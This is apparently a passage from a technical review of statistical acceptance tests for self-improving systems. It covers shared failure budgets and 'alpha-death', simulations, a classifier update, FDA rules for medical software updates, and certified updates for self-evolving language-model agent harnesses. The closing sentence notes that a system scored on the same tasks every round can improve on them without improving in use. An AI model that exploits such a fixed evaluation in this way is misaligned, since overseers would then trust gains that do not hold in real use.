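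At the looser tolerance, every run in which screening alone went wrong included at least one actually harmful change. Final performance was still only about two percentage points lower than with proper tests, presumably because later rounds could reverse a bad change.

Compared with testing each update at 5%, sharing one failure budget lost only 0.02 percentage points of a 30-point gain and used 8% more data. But it brought no visible benefit, since neither method made an error. With 2,000 runs, that puts the lifetime failure probability below about 0.2% for both.

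The loss is probably this small because there are only seven settings. A run can contain at most six real improvements in a row, and a good candidate that fails one test is likely to come up again.

At the stricter tolerance, the screen was enough, and the full tests only added overhead. This is presumably because a better setting there succeeds on every curve where a worse one does, so the worse one can't beat it on any sample.

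### Small gains suffer most

The second experiment uses artificial changes whose effects are known. At the start of a run, each proposed change has a 25% chance of being a strong improvement, a 20% chance of raising performance by 0.05, a 30% chance of having no effect and a 25% chance of lowering performance by 0.10. A strong improvement raises performance by 0.25 in some simulations and by 0.10 in others. Each test can again use at most 512 observations of +1 or −1. The table gives averages over 2,000 runs of 40 rounds.

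| | Strong gain 0.25, 5% per test | Strong gain 0.25, shared budget | Strong gain 0.10, 5% per test | Strong gain 0.10, shared budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a non-improving change | 3.95% | 0.15% | 3.95% | 0.15% |
| Runs with a harmful change | 0.05% | 0% | 0.05% | 0% |
| Improvements accepted per run | 5.36 | 5.03 | 1.30 | 0.32 |
| Total gain per run | 1.30 | 1.25 | 0.121 | 0.031 |
| Observations per run | 5,960 | 7,135 | 6,524 | 6,737 |

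When strong improvements were worth 0.25, sharing the budget reduced the total gain by 4% and required 20% more data. When they were worth 0.10, it reduced the gain by 74%. Wu and colleagues repeated both simulations, making strong improvements more likely as the system got better, and the losses were nearly the same, at 4% and 75%.

In return, dividing the budget mostly prevented changes that made no difference. When each test used a 5% limit, at most one run in 2,000 accepted a harmful change in any of the four simulations. Fewer than 4% of runs in each simulation accepted any non-improving change, so these tests would have met a lifetime limit of 5% without dividing the budget.

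These results don't mean that an operator can safely skip the shared budget. The harmful changes in the simulation all lowered performance by 0.10, enough for a test to catch them nearly every time. A change that lowered performance by 0.001 would pass almost as often as one with no effect.

Part of the 74% loss also comes from the test's fixed bet of 20%, which is too large for gains this small. Even when each attempt has a constant 5% failure allowance, the test usually misses a gain of 0.10, while the best possible test with 512 observations would accept it 73% of the time. By the 40th attempt under the shared budget, the test accepts that gain 1.0% of the time and the best possible test 4.0%.

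By then, the limit of 512 observations is the main obstacle, since 4,500 would be enough for a 90% chance. Planning for exactly 40 tests would also help. With the failure budget split equally among them, the best possible test could accept a gain of 0.10 about 22% of the time on each attempt.

### Two updates to an image classifier

The image classifier demonstration shows how a strict budget affects a very large gain and a tiny one. In each of two rounds, Wu and colleagues trained three copies of the current classifier with different learning rates and picked the most accurate. They then compared that copy with the current classifier on 25,000 random draws from a fixed pool of 49,968 images.

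The first candidate was right where the current classifier was wrong on 3,941 draws, and the reverse happened on 954, for an accuracy gain of 11.9 percentage points. This candidate would have passed even with a trillionth of its share of the failure budget. The second candidate's counts were 401 and 405, so it failed.

Wu and colleagues then scored all the classifiers on 12,804 separate images. The first update had raised accuracy from 65.36% to 77.35%, and the rejected candidate reached 77.39%, so rejecting it lost very little accuracy. If its true advantage was 0.04 percentage points, a test at that share of the budget would need almost three million pairs to have a 90% chance of confirming it, and a test at 5% would still need about 1.8 million. A test at 5% would have rejected the candidate too.

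The two tests also took little computing time, about a minute compared with about four hours for training. Testing would take longer for a system that has to collect its test data from real users.

### Later updates to medical models

Updates to medical software raise the same problem. The US Food and Drug Administration has traditionally approved such software in a fixed form and reviewed each later update separately. In *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) study rules that would approve updates automatically. They argue that a lifetime limit on bad approvals "inevitably" leaves little power to approve later updates, because each test uses up part of a budget that is never refilled. Statisticians call this alpha-death, after the Greek letter for a test's allowed error rate.

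Feng and colleagues simulated a failure budget that covers a moving window, not a lifetime. Their rule allows an expected 0.2 bad approvals within a window of 15 time steps, and each test's share becomes available again once the test leaves the window. Over 200 steps, this would allow more than two bad approvals on average.

Even this milder budget slowed improvement. The preprint (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) reports two simulations in which the proposed models mostly get better. The next table shows specificity, the share of people without the condition whom the model classifies correctly.

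| | Retraining on growing data: average over the run | Retraining on growing data: end of the run | Steps of 4 points: average over the run | Steps of 4 points: end of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.2% | 68.1% |
| Approve everything | 92.8% | 95.8% | 79.0% | 80.3% |
| Test at 5% against the latest approved model | 87.9% | 95.6% | 77.0% | 80.2% |
| Budget for each window | 85.8% | 95.4% | 75.3% | 80.1% |

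Sharing one failure budget reduced the average gain by 11% in the first simulation and 19% in the second, compared with testing each update at 5%. The final models were almost equally good, so the loss came from improvements arriving later.

In the first simulation, the developer keeps retraining whether or not the last model passed, so the next proposal includes any missed improvement and the combined gain is easier to confirm. In the second, each proposal builds on the latest approved model, so waiting doesn't make the next gain larger. Wu and colleagues' artificial changes work as in the second simulation, which helps explain why the small gains in their experiment were permanently lost.

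Feng and colleagues also simulated a developer whose models slowly get worse. Their tests allow a model to be up to five percentage points worse on one measure if it is better on another, so small losses can add up over many approvals. They call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. When each test compared the candidate only with the latest approved model, specificity fell from 78.7% to 71.9%. With the budgeted rule, it stayed at 78.1%. Feng and colleagues attribute this protection to the rule's comparison of each candidate with every model approved so far, rather than to its budget.

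### Too few good proposals or too little evidence?

When a system stops improving under strict tests, it may be proposing poor changes, or the tests may have too little data to confirm good ones. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works out how to tell these causes apart. The system in the paper rewrites its harness (the prompts, code and tools around a language model) but doesn't change the model itself.

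Let P be the chance that a proposed change meets a given target, and P⁺ the smaller chance that it beats the target by enough for the available data to confirm it. With N independent proposals, the chance of adopting a change that meets the target is at most 1 − (1 − P)ᴺ. Apart from a small allowance for statistical error, it is at least 1 − (1 − P⁺)ᴺ. The system needs better proposals if P is low, and more test data if P is high but P⁺ is low.

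They tried this on DS-1000, a benchmark of data science programming problems, with 288 proposed changes in groups of four. To meet the target, a change had to raise the overall success rate by at least 5 percentage points through tasks the system had previously failed, and the success rate on tasks it had previously solved could change by at most 50 percentage points on average.

Cai and colleagues generated the changes in three ways. On separate audit tasks, 39%, 26% and 34% of the changes met the target, about 95 in total. The original tests used only 48 tasks for each starting situation and confirmed two. With the most successful way of generating changes, up to 86% of the groups should have contained one that met the target, but only 2 of 24 groups led to an update.

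This suggests that the shortage was mainly of evidence. The figures are rough, though, with 90% intervals as wide as 14% to 65%. The target is also lax, because a loss of 50 points on solved tasks could easily outweigh a gain of 5 points elsewhere.

Cai and colleagues used additional runs to confirm that one rejected update was an improvement. It raised the success rate on the audit tasks by at least 5.6 points, with 95% confidence. In the original test, its estimated gain on previously failed tasks was 14.6 points, but the lower bound was 3.8, below the required 5. Each test covered a single update, so a small test set can block improvements even before an operator divides a failure budget among many rounds.

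The acceptance rule can also create a ceiling. One of their rules subtracts the largest permitted loss on previously solved tasks, even if the candidate has no such loss. If that limit is 5 points and every task is either a success or a failure, no candidate can pass once the system succeeds on about 95% of tasks. A second rule removes this ceiling by measuring each candidate's own losses. It still needs more data as the system approaches a perfect score, because the remaining gains get smaller. Cai and colleagues prove that for any valid test, the worst-case number of runs grows at least in inverse proportion to the remaining gap.

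*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* argues that the proposals matter more than the test, because a test can only choose among behaviors that the underlying language model already produces. Without any of the paper's self-improvement methods, four language models each solved between 18 and 28 of 52 software tasks. The strongest model failed the same ten tasks under every combination of methods.

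The paper's evidence about its shared-budget test is thin. In the run that used this test alone, the test accepted no changes, so the agent's configuration was effectively the same as the control's. The agent still solved 36 tasks and the control 29, so chance alone can produce a difference of seven. The full system solved only five more tasks than the control. It also left out the shared-budget test, because one round of the test took about 90 minutes, compared with 7 minutes for everything else. Without an audit of the rejected changes, nobody can tell whether the proposals were poor or the test was too strict.

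### Does a strict budget eventually stop all improvement?

Each attempt's share of a lifetime budget shrinks toward zero but never reaches it, and the data requirement rises slowly. For a gain of 0.1, the thousandth attempt needs three times as much data as a test at a constant 5%. An operator who can keep enlarging the batches can therefore keep accepting improvements of that size indefinitely. Wu and colleagues prove that acceptances must eventually stop, but their proof applies only if there is a limit on how strong the evidence from one batch can be.

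Such a limit is common because test data takes money or time to collect. The gains may also shrink. If each gain is half the size of the last, confirming the tenth takes about 260,000 times as much data as confirming the first, even without a lifetime budget. Stopping before the tenth loses only 0.2% of the total possible gain. A system with a steady supply of small improvements loses far more by stopping, unless the developer can combine several of them into one candidate.

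*PACE* tests every change at the same failure probability. This avoids the growing loss of improvement but provides no lifetime guarantee.

Reusing earlier results can reduce the amount of testing needed while keeping the guarantee. In *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consider a program that compares every candidate with the current version on the same set of tasks. Before each round, their method uses old scores to predict the difference on each task. It then collects new scores in random order and tests only how far the predictions were off. Poor predictions make a test take longer but don't weaken the guarantee, and all rounds can share one failure budget.

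Wang and colleagues tested the method on six recorded sequences in which a language model rewrote its own instructions. The method needed 19.4% of the possible scores on average and made no wrong decisions. With the same amount of evaluation, the program could run three times as many rounds as it could by scoring every candidate on every task. Most of this saving probably comes from random sampling and early stopping. In one early round that they show in detail, reusing old scores reduced the number of new ones needed only from 4,886 to 4,729, out of a possible 27,000, although the saving grew in later rounds.

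A fixed set of tasks also limits how much testing a late update can require. Once the operator has scored both versions on every task, the comparison is exact and uses none of the failure budget, so a real improvement on those tasks can be confirmed however small the update's share of the budget is. In Wu and colleagues' second image test, scoring both classifiers on all 49,968 images would have shown which was more accurate on that pool. But the guarantee then covers only those tasks, and a system that receives feedback on the same tasks every round can improve on them without improving in use.
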